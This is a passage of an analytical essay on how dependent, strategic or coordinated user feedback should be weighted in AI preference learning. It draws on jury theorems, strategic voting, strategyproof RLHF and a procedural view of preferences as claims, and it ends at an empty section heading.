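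Barnett builds a general test from this, based on how likely the second person was to agree with the first, leaving aside what the second person actually concluded. If agreement was certain, the two opinions together are worth only as much as the first alone. By this test, a thousand users who each look up waiters' pay in the same official table have supplied one report between them, assuming they all read it correctly. The test also applies to persuasion. If Beth convinces Chad with an argument, but is so charismatic that a bad argument would have worked just as well, Chad's support adds little.

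Vetting adds evidence when an onlooker did not already know its outcome. Suppose the onlooker thinks Beth is equally likely to be a strong student, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. To the onlooker, Beth's answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Chad knows which she is, and he copies her answer only if she is a strong student. Otherwise he leaves the question blank. If the onlooker sees Beth's answer on Chad's paper, the probability rises to 90%, because Chad's copying shows that Beth is a strong student.

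But the onlooker's confidence would have risen just as much if Chad had been ill on the day of the exam and had merely mentioned that Beth was a strong student. Barnett concludes that Chad's favourable assessment of Beth is the evidence, and that the copied answer adds nothing to it. An onlooker who already knew about the assessment could predict the copied answer and would learn nothing more from it.

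The example also fits Goldman's formula. As far as the onlooker can tell, Chad is more likely to copy Beth when she is right (64%) than when she is wrong (17%), because a correct answer is a sign of a strong student. Chad is therefore not a non-discriminating reflector, and his agreement raises the odds that Beth is right from 7:3 to 9:1. So Goldman can keep his formula and accept most of what Coady and Lackey say about vetting, but he has to give up his claim that fully dependent opinions never add anything.

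Vetting can add only so much confidence. A thousand students who all vetted Beth and copied her answer could not raise the onlooker's confidence above 90%, because none of them checked the answer itself. Similarly, if thousands of discerning users repeat a newspaper's figure for waiters' pay, a developer has good reason to think the newspaper is generally reliable, but those users would not have caught a mistake in this particular figure.

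An opinion can be unpredictable without being valuable, as in noisy copying, the case with the die in the table above. Chad is right 72% of the time, and nobody can be sure in advance that he will agree with Beth. But once we have Beth's answer, we learn from Chad's only how the die probably landed. Barnett treats this as a mixture of dependence and irrelevant noise. Goldman's multiplier gives the right result without a special category, so it is the better test when the two seem to differ.

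A person can also depend on a group without depending on any one member of it. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn asks three friends who have worked separately and adopts the most popular answer. If each friend is right 5/6 of the time, Dawn is right about 93% of the time, more often than any one friend. Yet Dawn's answer adds no information for someone who already has the three friends' answers. Likewise, a user who reads the existing ratings and then votes with the majority adds no information to those ratings.

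Barnett adds that we should judge dependence opinion by opinion, not person by person. Suppose Chad copies Beth only on questions where she is very sure, and works out the rest alone. Their agreement should count as one opinion on the questions he copied and as more than one on the rest. A reward model that gave each user a fixed reliability weight, or even a fixed discount for copying, would not capture this difference.

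### When dependence makes agreement stronger

Suppose Beth and Chad are each still right 5/6 of the time but have different strengths, so that at least one of them is right on every question. They agree on two questions out of three and are always right when they do, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two people who answer independently. Barnett admits that such perfect complements are unrealistic, but milder versions are easy to imagine, such as a waiter and a tax official who make different mistakes about pay.

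Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues more generally that we can't rank the trustworthiness of two groups by how independent their members are. Members of a less independent group agree more often, which makes their consensus less trustworthy if the extra agreement is mainly on false claims and more trustworthy if it is mainly on true ones. For example, two experts who talk may rule out an error that neither could have ruled out alone. We need to know something about how a group reasons to tell whether dependence makes its consensus more or less trustworthy.

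Most users who share a source are probably not like this, because a shared source tends to produce shared mistakes. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives a simple example in which two friends, Alex and Jessie, each say that a storm is coming. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and the figures are consistent with each friend also relaying a forecast correctly 80% of the time. Alex's report raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. Jessie's report then raises it to 82% if the two saw separate forecasts, but only to 76% if they saw the same one.

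If both friends saw the same forecast, the second report still helps, because it makes it more likely that Alex relayed the forecast correctly. But however many friends report that forecast, they can only establish what it was, so the probability can never exceed 80%. If each friend had seen a separate forecast, the probability would approach certainty as more of them agreed.

### How many voices a crowd is worth

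With thousands of users, a developer can't assess each report in turn. A common shortcut is to calculate the effective number, meaning the number of independent reports that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. For n reports with an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of the share of correct votes, which the previous section gave as p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Setting this equal to p(1 − p)/m, the variance for m independent people, and solving for m gives the effective number. As n grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

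| Reports received | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 990 | 100 | 11 |

The shortcut works well for averages. Suppose users guess waiters' hourly pay, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.09, the average of an unlimited number of guesses still has a standard deviation of $1.20, the same as the average of about 11 independent guesses. The formula also gives the right answer, exactly 1,001, for the 10,010 users in households of ten who vote as one.

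The formula can badly mislead for majority votes. At a correlation of 0.09 it gives about 11 voices, and a majority of 11 independent people who are each right 60% of the time is right 75% of the time. But when the correlation is 0.09 because 30% of voters copy an opinion leader, the majority of a large group is right only 60% of the time, no better than one person. With the shared article, where the correlation was 0.125, the formula instead underestimates the majority's accuracy. It gives eight voices, whose majority would be right 71% of the time if a coin broke ties, while a large crowd of readers reached 75%.

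The formula fails because it matches only the spread of the votes, while a majority is right or wrong depending on which side of one half they fall. In the opinion-leader case, 72% of a large crowd votes correctly when the leader is right, and 58% votes incorrectly when the leader is wrong. Someone who knew how competent the voters were and how many of them copied could therefore almost always be correct by siding with a 72% majority and against a 58% one. The crowd's votes contain far more information than 11 independent votes would, but taking a simple majority wastes it. Among readers of the shared article, the size of the majority gives no such clue, because they split 70 to 30 whether the article is sound or misleading.

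### Agreement that is too good to be true

All these calculations require knowing how the reports are connected. A developer usually doesn't know this and has to make an assumption. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence of a connection, we may assume that one expert holding an opinion doesn't change the probability that another holds it, given whether the opinion is true. A novice could then count the experts on each side. Goldman answered that people who work in the same field are very often influenced, directly or indirectly, by the same third party, so independence is a poor default assumption.

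Even good information about the connections may not be enough. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who has heard from both Alex and Jessie, and suppose that we hear only from Danny. It should matter whether Alex and Jessie saw the same forecast, but we can't use the standard Bayesian method to work out how much. The method needs a figure for how Danny responds to each combination of reports, and that figure would already have to include the right allowance for dependence. Like Danny's, many users' reports sum up conversations that a developer never sees.

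A small chance of a hidden connection can matter a great deal. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculate the probability that a suspect is guilty when every witness picks that suspect out of a police line-up. They assume even odds of guilt and use an experiment with a simulated crime to estimate that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that each witness then has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. The table gives the results.

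| Witnesses, all in agreement | No line-up is biased | 1% of line-ups are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 50% |

Once three witnesses have identified a suspect, each further identification lowers the probability of guilt. People's memories are poor, so ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 attempts, whereas at a biased line-up all ten would pick the suspect about 35% of the time. Ten identifications therefore suggest that the line-up was biased, in which case they are not evidence of guilt. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten identifications are weaker evidence than three.

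Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. Using modern estimates of how often juries err, they find that the probability of guilt would fall as the vote approached unanimity. They caution that the exact figures are probably wrong because the judges talked to one another.

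The same reasoning applies to users. Suppose each user is right 60% of the time about whether waiters live mainly on tips, but there is a 1% chance that a widely read article has made every user 95% likely to say yes, whatever the truth. If 14 out of 20 users say yes, the probability that they are right is about 96%. If all 20 say yes, the odds are about 200 to 1 that the article is responsible, and the probability that they are right drops to about 50%. The six dissenters make the majority more believable because that much disagreement would be very unlikely if the article had influenced everyone.

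This happens only when honest, independent people would be unlikely to agree so completely. If users are right 99% of the time, we should expect 20 matching answers, and the article remains an unlikely explanation. The drop to 50% also requires a faulty procedure that doesn't respond to the truth at all. Gunn and colleagues note that if it still responds slightly, confidence falls at first and then rises again as reports accumulate. So a developer who gets near-unanimous feedback has to judge how hard the question was for the people who answered it.

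## The case that user input is strategic

A user who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 may enter 0 to pull the average down if the system averages the scores. A developer who sees the 0 can't tell what the user thinks of the answer without knowing how the user expected the scores to be combined.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that developers obtain feedback through a mechanism, meaning a set of rules for collecting and combining reports, and that those rules affect what people report. This can happen even if nobody is being manipulative. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about how capable an AI agent was also changed the preferences they reported. For instance, someone might approve of a risky route because they expect the trained agent to follow it perfectly.

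Condorcet's theorem and the arithmetic of second opinions both start from the probability that a report is correct. If people choose their reports to influence the result, we have to work out what someone with a given belief would report under the rule in use before we can estimate that probability.

### A vote that matters only in a tie

Even people who want the same thing can have reason to hide their judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury of nine that decides by majority, where every juror wants the correct verdict. One juror believes the defendant is guilty. Her vote can change the verdict only if the other eight are split 4–4, so she asks what she should believe in that case. Four competent colleagues would think the defendant innocent, which gives her more reason for doubt. She may therefore vote "innocent" even though she believes the defendant is guilty.

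Whether she should do so depends on how much evidence each kind of opinion provides. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror forms the right impression 70% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The eight divided opinions then cancel out, and she should follow her own.

Now suppose that guilty defendants look guilty to a juror 90% of the time, but innocent ones look guilty 40% of the time. Each impression of guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while each impression of innocence divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the defendant looks guilty to her, the juror should think guilt 69% likely based on that impression alone. Adding four more impressions of guilt and four of innocence lowers that to 4%, so she should vote "innocent".

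Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that the problem is general. Even though their voters all want the better option, sincere voting by everyone is usually not a Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one voter could do better by changing only their own vote. In a large electorate, sincere voting is an equilibrium only in special cases like the first example, where people judge equally well whichever answer is true.

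The juror's reasoning can't be a policy for everyone, because she learns something from a 4–4 split only if her colleagues vote as they believe. But a different voting rule can make honesty the best choice for the same nine people with the same evidence. Suppose the second example required seven votes out of nine to convict. A juror's vote would then matter only when the others were split 6–2 in favour of guilt. If she has an impression of guilt, the odds of guilt are then about 8 to 1. If she has an impression of innocence, they are about 5 to 3 against. In both cases, she should vote as she believes.

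### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

Courts often require unanimous verdicts to protect innocent defendants. In 1998 the political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that jurors who vote strategically can undermine this protection.

Suppose again that each juror forms the right impression 70% of the time and wants whichever verdict is more likely to be correct. A juror who thinks the defendant innocent can affect the verdict only if everyone else has voted "guilty", and in that case the juror's own impression is probably wrong. Such jurors therefore have a reason to vote "guilty" some of the time. Let s be the probability that they do. In a jury of n, the equilibrium value of s satisfies

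0.3 · (0.7 + 0.3s)^(n − 1) = 0.7 · (0.3 + 0.7s)^(n − 1).

The left side is the probability that one juror has an impression of innocence and all the others vote "guilty" when the defendant is guilty. The right side is the same probability when the defendant is innocent. When the two are equal, the juror has no reason to prefer either vote and is willing to choose between them at random.

| Jurors | "Guilty" votes from those who think the defendant innocent | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
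|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% |

Twelve jurors who vote honestly would unanimously convict an innocent defendant about once in two million trials, but strategic voting raises the rate to about one in five, and enlarging the jury raises it further. Eleven jurors deciding by majority would have no reason to vote dishonestly, and they would convict 8% of innocent defendants and acquit 8% of guilty ones.

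Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in a laboratory experiment published in 2000. They replaced the defendant with a jar that held either seven red balls and three blue or the reverse. Each participant privately saw the colour of one ball, so the evidence was right 70% of the time, and then voted on which jar it was. Groups of three or six used either majority rule or a rule that required unanimity for one of the two verdicts. Everyone in a group earned more if its verdict was correct.

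When a verdict required unanimity, participants whose ball pointed against it still voted for it 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%. In groups of three under majority rule, hardly anyone voted against their evidence.

The theory did less well at predicting group decisions. Groups in the experiment made fewer errors equivalent to false convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had concluded. Moderate departures from equilibrium can make a large difference. If jurors in groups of six who think the defendant innocent vote "guilty" 48% of the time instead of the equilibrium 65%, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant falls from 19% to about 7%. So the experiment is good evidence that people respond to the voting rule, but weaker evidence that their response ruins the group's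 decision.

### How strategic voters can still find the truth

Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that strategic voting need not make a group with a common aim less accurate. The combination of voting strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right is an equilibrium, because no member can raise that chance by voting differently. It is also at least as accurate as honest voting.

We can see this in the jury of nine to whom innocent defendants often look guilty. If all nine vote honestly and the majority decides, they reach the wrong verdict 13% of the time. If two always vote "innocent" and the other seven vote honestly, the error rate falls to 6%, and no juror could lower it further by changing only their own vote. The two fixed votes compensate for a rule that convicts too easily. But McLennan's theorem doesn't show that people will find such an arrangement. If all nine always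 vote "innocent", no single juror can change the verdict, so that is an equilibrium too.

In the better arrangement, the verdict is more trustworthy than the individual votes. Two of the votes show nothing about what those jurors believe, so a developer who read every vote as a belief would misjudge them, even though the group usually got the right answer.

The size of a majority can mislead in a similar way. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1997), in *Voting Behavior and Information Aggregation in Elections with Private Information*, studied large elections in which voters have different preferences and different information. In equilibrium, almost all voters ignore their private information, yet the election produces the same winner as it would if everyone knew everything. A candidate who needs x% of the vote to win almost certainly gets close to x%, so a vote share near 67% under a two-thirds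 rule would reflect the rule rather than the strength of the evidence. They also found that elections generally lose this accuracy when the distribution of preferences in the population is uncertain, and a company with millions of users is unlikely to know that distribution.

Discussion is another remedy. In 2000 Peter Coughlan showed that jurors with similar standards of proof have reason to share their impressions honestly in a straw poll before the binding vote. They can then all vote for the verdict that the pooled evidence supports, and the unanimity rule does no harm. If their standards differ too much, some would gain by misreporting their impressions. Guarnaschelli and colleagues also ran their experiment with a straw poll, and most participants truthfully reported the ball they drew. Users who rate a chatbot alone, with a thumbs up or down, cannot pool what they know in this way.

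Many voters may not be strategic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some people lack the ability or the wish to work out such strategies, and others value honesty or enjoy expressing an opinion. In a large group, even a slight preference for honesty can be enough to make someone vote sincerely, because one vote rarely decides the outcome. If voters are each right 60% of the time, a given vote breaks a tie among the others 23% of the time in a group of nine, but only about once in 29 billion votes in a group of 1,001. Acharya and Meirowitz (2017) show in *Sincere voting in large elections* that sincere voting can also be an equilibrium in a large electorate if some of the voters have no information favouring either option.

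The argument from rare ties applies less well to preference learning, where one report can change the result without breaking a tie. When 100 users split 60–40 between two answers, one more vote for the leading answer raises the fitted score gap from 0.41 to 0.42. Each user's influence is roughly inversely proportional to the number of users, whereas the chance of deciding a majority vote usually shrinks far faster as users are added. For someone who gives an occasional thumbs-down, the influence is still probably too small to be worth a lie. A restaurant owners' association may find lying worthwhile because it has more at stake and can ask many members to do the same.

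### When users want different things

Restaurant owners and diners may agree about what waiters earn and still disagree about what advice a chatbot should give on tipping. McLennan's theorem doesn't apply here because the users have no common aim, and one user can gain at another's expense by reporting strategically.

In the laboratory, some people misreport under these conditions, but most do not. *Information and strategic voting* describes an experiment in which participants with conflicting preferences voted on three options. Each participant's second choice was worth either little to them or nearly as much as their favourite. The table shows how often participants voted for their second choice instead of their favourite.

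| Value of the second choice | Voters did not know others' preferences | Voters knew others' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 17% |
| High | 19% | 25% |

People voted strategically more often when they knew what others wanted and when they lost little by compromising. Even then, about three quarters voted for their favourite.

As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, standard preference learning implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule under which voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. An answer's score depends on how it does against every alternative, including ones with no chance of winning. A user can therefore lower the score of a strong rival to their favorite by claiming to prefer an answer that nobody likes over it.

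Suppose a chatbot could tell visitors that they should tip 20% (A), that tipping is optional (B), or that it is illegal (C). Of 100 users, 55 prefer A to B, 45 prefer B to A, and all 100 rank C last. The table gives each answer's average share of wins against the other two.

| What users report | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0 |
| 11 of B's supporters claim to prefer C to A | 0.72 | 0.725 | 0.055 |
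| Both sides rank C above their rival | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Eleven users are enough to put B ahead. They can do this while truthfully reporting which of A and B they prefer, so A still wins the head-to-head comparison 55–45. If both sides exaggerate, A wins again, but the false claim that tipping is illegal scores higher than B.

Real users have less control than this. The proof that preference learning follows the Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, with a separate score for each answer. But the company chooses which answers a user sees, and the reward model generalises from one prompt to others in ways that users can't easily predict. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand how the system combines their reports. Most chatbot users don't understand this, but people can also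 adapt through experience. The same paper compares raters to social media users who rewrite their posts to get past a moderation filter.

### What it costs to guarantee honesty

A developer could try to design a strategyproof training method, meaning one in which no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the trade-offs this would involve.

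In the model, each answer has measurable features, such as how funny or accurate it is, and each rater gives every feature a weight. A rater's satisfaction with an answer is the weighted sum of its features. The developer wants to maximise the total satisfaction of all raters but sees only their comparisons between answers. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula when they compare answers, but they can use weights that differ from their true ones.

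In one of the paper's examples, we can imagine that the first rater cares only about humour and the second only about accuracy. A balanced answer scores ½ on both features, and a joke scores ¾ on humour and 0 on accuracy. If both raters are honest, the balanced answer wins with a total of 1 against ¾. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like humour, the balanced answer's reported total drops to ½, and the joke wins. The first rater's satisfaction rises from ½ to ¾, while the second's falls from ½ to 0. A similar lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF, which protects whichever rater appears worst off, because pretending to dislike accuracy makes the first rater appear worst off.

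In the worst case, one dishonest rater can eliminate nearly all of the group's satisfaction. This requires a method that lets one rater's preferences weigh as much as everyone else's combined. Suppose that one rater cares only about humour and everyone else cares about accuracy. The system must choose between a highly accurate answer and one with a trace of humour and many emojis, which nobody values. If the humour lover claims to want emojis as strongly as all the other raters together want accuracy, the second answer wins. The group's satisfaction falls from nearly the maximum to nearly zero, while the humour lover gains only the trace of humour.

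Ruling out such lies completely can also lead to much worse results. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof relies on a theorem from the 1970s, in which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that a non-random voting rule with at least three possible outcomes can be strategyproof only if one fixed person always decides.

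For example, ten raters might each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. Another answer is everyone's second choice and is worth nearly 1 to each rater, so choosing it would give a total of nearly 10. A dictator would choose their own favourite, for a total of about 1. Choosing the dictator at random gives no one a reason to lie, but it doesn't raise the total. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this random method as its main example of strategyproofness.

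### The median and its limits

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the worst case under an extra assumption. It has three steps.

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

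Suppose a rater likes humour but the median weight on humour is negative. Claiming to like humour even more does not change the median, and claiming to dislike it can only move the median further from what the rater wants. For this reasoning to hold across many features, the system must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. It could not do so in the choice between the balanced answer and the joke, where more humour meant less accuracy. Many real choices involve similar trade-offs.

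The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can tip a median from one side of zero to the other. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the rater supplies, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound on how far the result falls short of the best possible total has one part that shrinks as more raters join and another that grows. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the growing part constant. This might be feasible with a few dozen hired raters, but hardly with millions of users who each give feedback only occasionally.

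Taking the median also ignores how strongly people feel, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. If 80% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 20% give it +10, the average is +1.2, but the median stays at −1 however many raters join in the same proportions. The low-income students who badly needed to hear about the Pell Grant would lose out under this method too.

The guarantee limits what one rater can gain while everyone else's reports stay fixed, but two raters who coordinate can gain much more. Suppose three raters each give a different feature a weight of 5 and the other two features a weight of −1. The median weight is −1 on every feature, so the system minimises all three. If the first two raters agree to report positive weights for each other's favourite feature, the medians for those two features become positive. With features that range from −1 to 1, each partner's satisfaction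 rises from −3 to 5, while the third rater's falls from −3 to −7. A person with several accounts could do the same alone, because the method would treat each account as a separate rater.

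## The case that preferences are claims and need no independence

Suppose a restaurant owners' association tells its members to mark down a chatbot's answer about waiters' pay. Their ratings would mislead a developer who wants to know what waiters earn. But suppose the association instead asks its members to object to how the chatbot describes their restaurants. Each owner has a business at stake, and talking to one another first seems a poor reason to listen to any of them less.

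On a procedural view, a preference is a claim, meaning that its holder has a right to be heard when a decision affects them. A developer who hears claims isn't estimating a hidden fact, so there is no estimate for copying or coordination to distort. McMurray distinguishes voting that pools information among people who share an aim, as in Condorcet's theorem, from voting that resolves conflicts of interest in favour of the larger group. For the second purpose, it doesn't matter whether the group's members reached their views separately.

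*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives an early version of this view for AI. It argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true ones. *A matter of principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. According to the University of Oxford's abstract for a talk on this account, the usual alignment targets, such as following users' intentions, neglect the need to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it affects.

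Having a right to be heard does not entitle people to get their way. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy preferences that are prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, and concludes that preferences are evidence for alignment but not its final standard. Supporters of the procedural view can agree that some claims should lose, and can stay neutral on whether questions of value have correct answers. But they reject the idea that a claim should count for less because other people share it.

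### Equal standing

Elections give a voter who copies a spouse the same single vote as a voter who decides alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one defence of this practice, which holds that excluding people from a democratic decision is unfair even if we could prove them incompetent. The philosopher David Estlund takes a more qualified position. He accepts that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Giving someone a tenth of a vote partially excludes them, and the fact that they agree with their friends would be a weak justification for doing so.

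Majority rule can also be defended without appealing to correct answers. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats voters alike, treats options alike, and lets one voter break a tie by changing their vote.

Discounting votes for dependence violates the condition that voters be treated alike, because the winner can change when two voters swap ballots. Suppose five people vote, and three of them live together and so share one vote, a third each. If the household votes for A and the other two vote for B, B wins by 2 to 1. If one member of the household then swaps ballots with an outsider, there are still three ballots for A and two for B, but A wins by 1.67 to 1.33.

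### The right to organise

Everyone who signs a petition endorses the same text, often because a friend or a campaign group sent it to them. The signatures are therefore very far from independent in the sense the jury theorems require. Yet the British Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures, regardless of how many signatories thought of the idea themselves.

Trade unions exist so that many workers can make the same demand at once, because an employer can easily refuse one worker who asks for a rise. Many countries protect workers' right to bargain together, and an employer who treated the union's demand as one person's opinion would defeat the purpose of that protection.

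Organising can also help people recognise their own interests. Miller (1996), in *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, restates the economist Anthony Downs's argument that voters have little reason to study an issue, since one vote almost never decides the outcome. A union can pay someone to study it for all its members. The members' reports will then be more alike, but each may also better reflect what that member needs.

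These arguments do not apply to questions of fact. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, uses jury theorems to argue that a large majority will probably pick the policy that best promotes the public good, but only if people vote on their own best judgment and not with a bloc or faction. The arguments also do not excuse lying about what one wants. In the strategic example, two of the three raters gained by claiming to like features they disliked. A developer who ignored those reports would not be ignoring anyone's actual preferences.

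### Norms that consist in what people do and expect

Some norms exist only because people follow one another. The philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* arguably still provides the standard account of these norms, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). A convention solves a coordination problem, in which people want to act alike but could do so in several ways. For example, people in some groups greet each other by shaking hands and in others by bowing, and either works if everyone in the group does it.

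In the definition that Smit quotes from Lewis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants the last person to conform too, provided the rest do;
- everyone would feel the same about some alternative regularity, provided the rest followed that one instead.

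Lewis later loosened these conditions to allow exceptions.

The last two conditions make dependence part of what a convention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the example of Americans driving on the right. If each of them would keep right whatever the others did, keeping right would only be a habit they happened to share. A visitor who asks a chatbot which side to drive on needs to know what other drivers do. Knowing that a million drivers keep right fully answers the question, even if they all copied one another.

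Tipping is different because it costs the diner money. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules like this, which often go against narrow self-interest. Such a norm exists if enough people know that the rule applies to the situation and prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to. A diner who would stop tipping if everyone else stopped is therefore a typical follower of the norm, while one who would tip regardless is closer to following a personal moral rule.

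Bicchieri also describes a culture in which many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet bribes are common and tolerated. A developer who counted opinions there would get a different answer from one who counted bribes. To learn a social norm, the developer has to ask what people do and what they think others expect, as well as what they approve of. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related criticism that current training methods conflate judgments about a particular norm with people's overall preferences. A user who resents tipping may mark down an answer that correctly describes the local norm.

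### When each voter reports their own interest

Jury theorems usually assume one correct answer for everybody. Miller instead gives each voter a "true" interest, defined as what that voter would choose if fully informed. Competence p is the probability that a voter votes for that interest. The group's decision is correct if it matches what most members would choose if fully informed.

Suppose a coding assistant can either explain every change it makes or just make the change. Explanations would be better for a share M of its users, where M is more than one half. Some of these users will mistakenly vote against explanations, and some of the others will mistakenly vote for them, so the expected vote for explanations is

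pM + (1 − p)(1 − M).

With M = 0.6 and p = 0.7, this comes to 0.42 + 0.12 = 54%. The errors shrink the majority's lead but don't reverse it. If the errors are independent, the majority's preference wins about 80% of the time with 101 users and over 99% of the time with 1,001.

The result can reverse if the minority understands its interests better. In a large crowd, the majority wins only if

M / (1 − M) > (p of the minority − ½) / (p of the majority − ½).

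Suppose 60% of users are beginners who need explanations and recognise their interest 60% of the time, while the other 40% are experienced programmers who don't need explanations and recognise their interest 90% of the time. Explanations get only 40% of the vote. Beginners would have to outnumber programmers by more than 4 to 1 for explanations to win, but the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. Adding users in the same proportions makes this wrong result more certain.

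Miller tested the idea on American election surveys from 1984 and 1988. According to Miller's 1994 draft, only 56% of respondents in 1984 placed Walter Mondale to the left of Ronald Reagan. If those who saw no difference or didn't know had guessed, about 70% would have been right. Miller then compared simulated referendums on single issues with simulated elections in which people chose the candidate who seemed closer to them on the issue. The results differed little, despite the individual mistakes.

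These theorems still require people's mistakes to be independent. Once we fix everyone's interests, one person's mistake about their own interest must not make another's more likely. The interests themselves can be closely linked. If a thousand beginners want explanations because they all took the same confusing course, their votes agree for a reason that the vote is supposed to register. A misleading advertisement, by contrast, can lead many people to make the same mistake. If it turned more than a sixth of the beginners against explanations, the beginners would lose the vote, however many users took part and even if all users would otherwise judge perfectly.

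Many real questions involve both interests and facts. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, models an election in which one option may be better for everyone or only for some, and no voter knows which. Odora identifies conditions under which even an unlimited electorate is not certain to decide correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is an open question whether groups do better when people vote for their own good or for what they believe is the common good.

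### Ten users with one hardship

Suppose a chatbot recommends restaurants and its developer can add one more piece of information to each recommendation. A hundred users send requests. Ninety of them ask for 30 different things, such as noise levels or parking, with three people asking for each. The other ten use wheelchairs, belong to the same association, and all send the sentence "Say whether there are steps at the entrance."

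If each person counts once, the ten users' request is the most popular. In the table, the ten together count as 10 / (1 + 9ρ) people under the effective-number formula, while each of the other users still counts as one.

| How the ten are counted | Weight of their request | Weight of each other request | Rank out of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ten people | 10 | 3 | first |
| With ρ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3 | last |
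| As one voice (ρ = 1) | 1 | 3 | last |

The wheelchair users fall from first to last because they have the same problem and describe it in the same words, while people who merely have different tastes keep their full weight. Discounting agreement will tend to hurt any group whose members share a hardship, especially if they have organised to do something about it.

The discount is a mistake here because each of the ten faces the difficulty. If all ten also wrote that a café has a step at the door, but nine had heard this from the tenth, the developer would have only one independent report about the café. Each of the ten would still have a claim based on the difficulty they face.

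Counting everyone once may not be enough to protect the ten wheelchair users. If all hundred users voted on whether to add a line about steps to every answer, the ten could lose by 90 to 10. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose the line benefits each wheelchair user by 12 points and annoys each of the other ninety by 1 point. Adding it then gives a net gain of 120 − 90 = 30 points. If the ten count as one voice, the sum becomes 12 − 90 = −78, and the developer leaves the line out. But weighing claims by strength gives people a reason to exaggerate.

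### Fake accounts are not people

Claims belong to people, so a restaurant owner with 200 accounts has only one claim. A system can therefore give every claim full weight without counting fraudulent accounts. In 2016 the British Parliament removed about 77,000 fraudulent signatures from a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. It kept the other signatures, more than four million of them, even though they all supported the same text.

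The procedural view therefore makes identity checks important, but few chatbots have them. A developer who instead penalises similar messages will catch some fake accounts but also silence the wheelchair users, because organised people and fake accounts can look alike.

### Conformity can hide dissent

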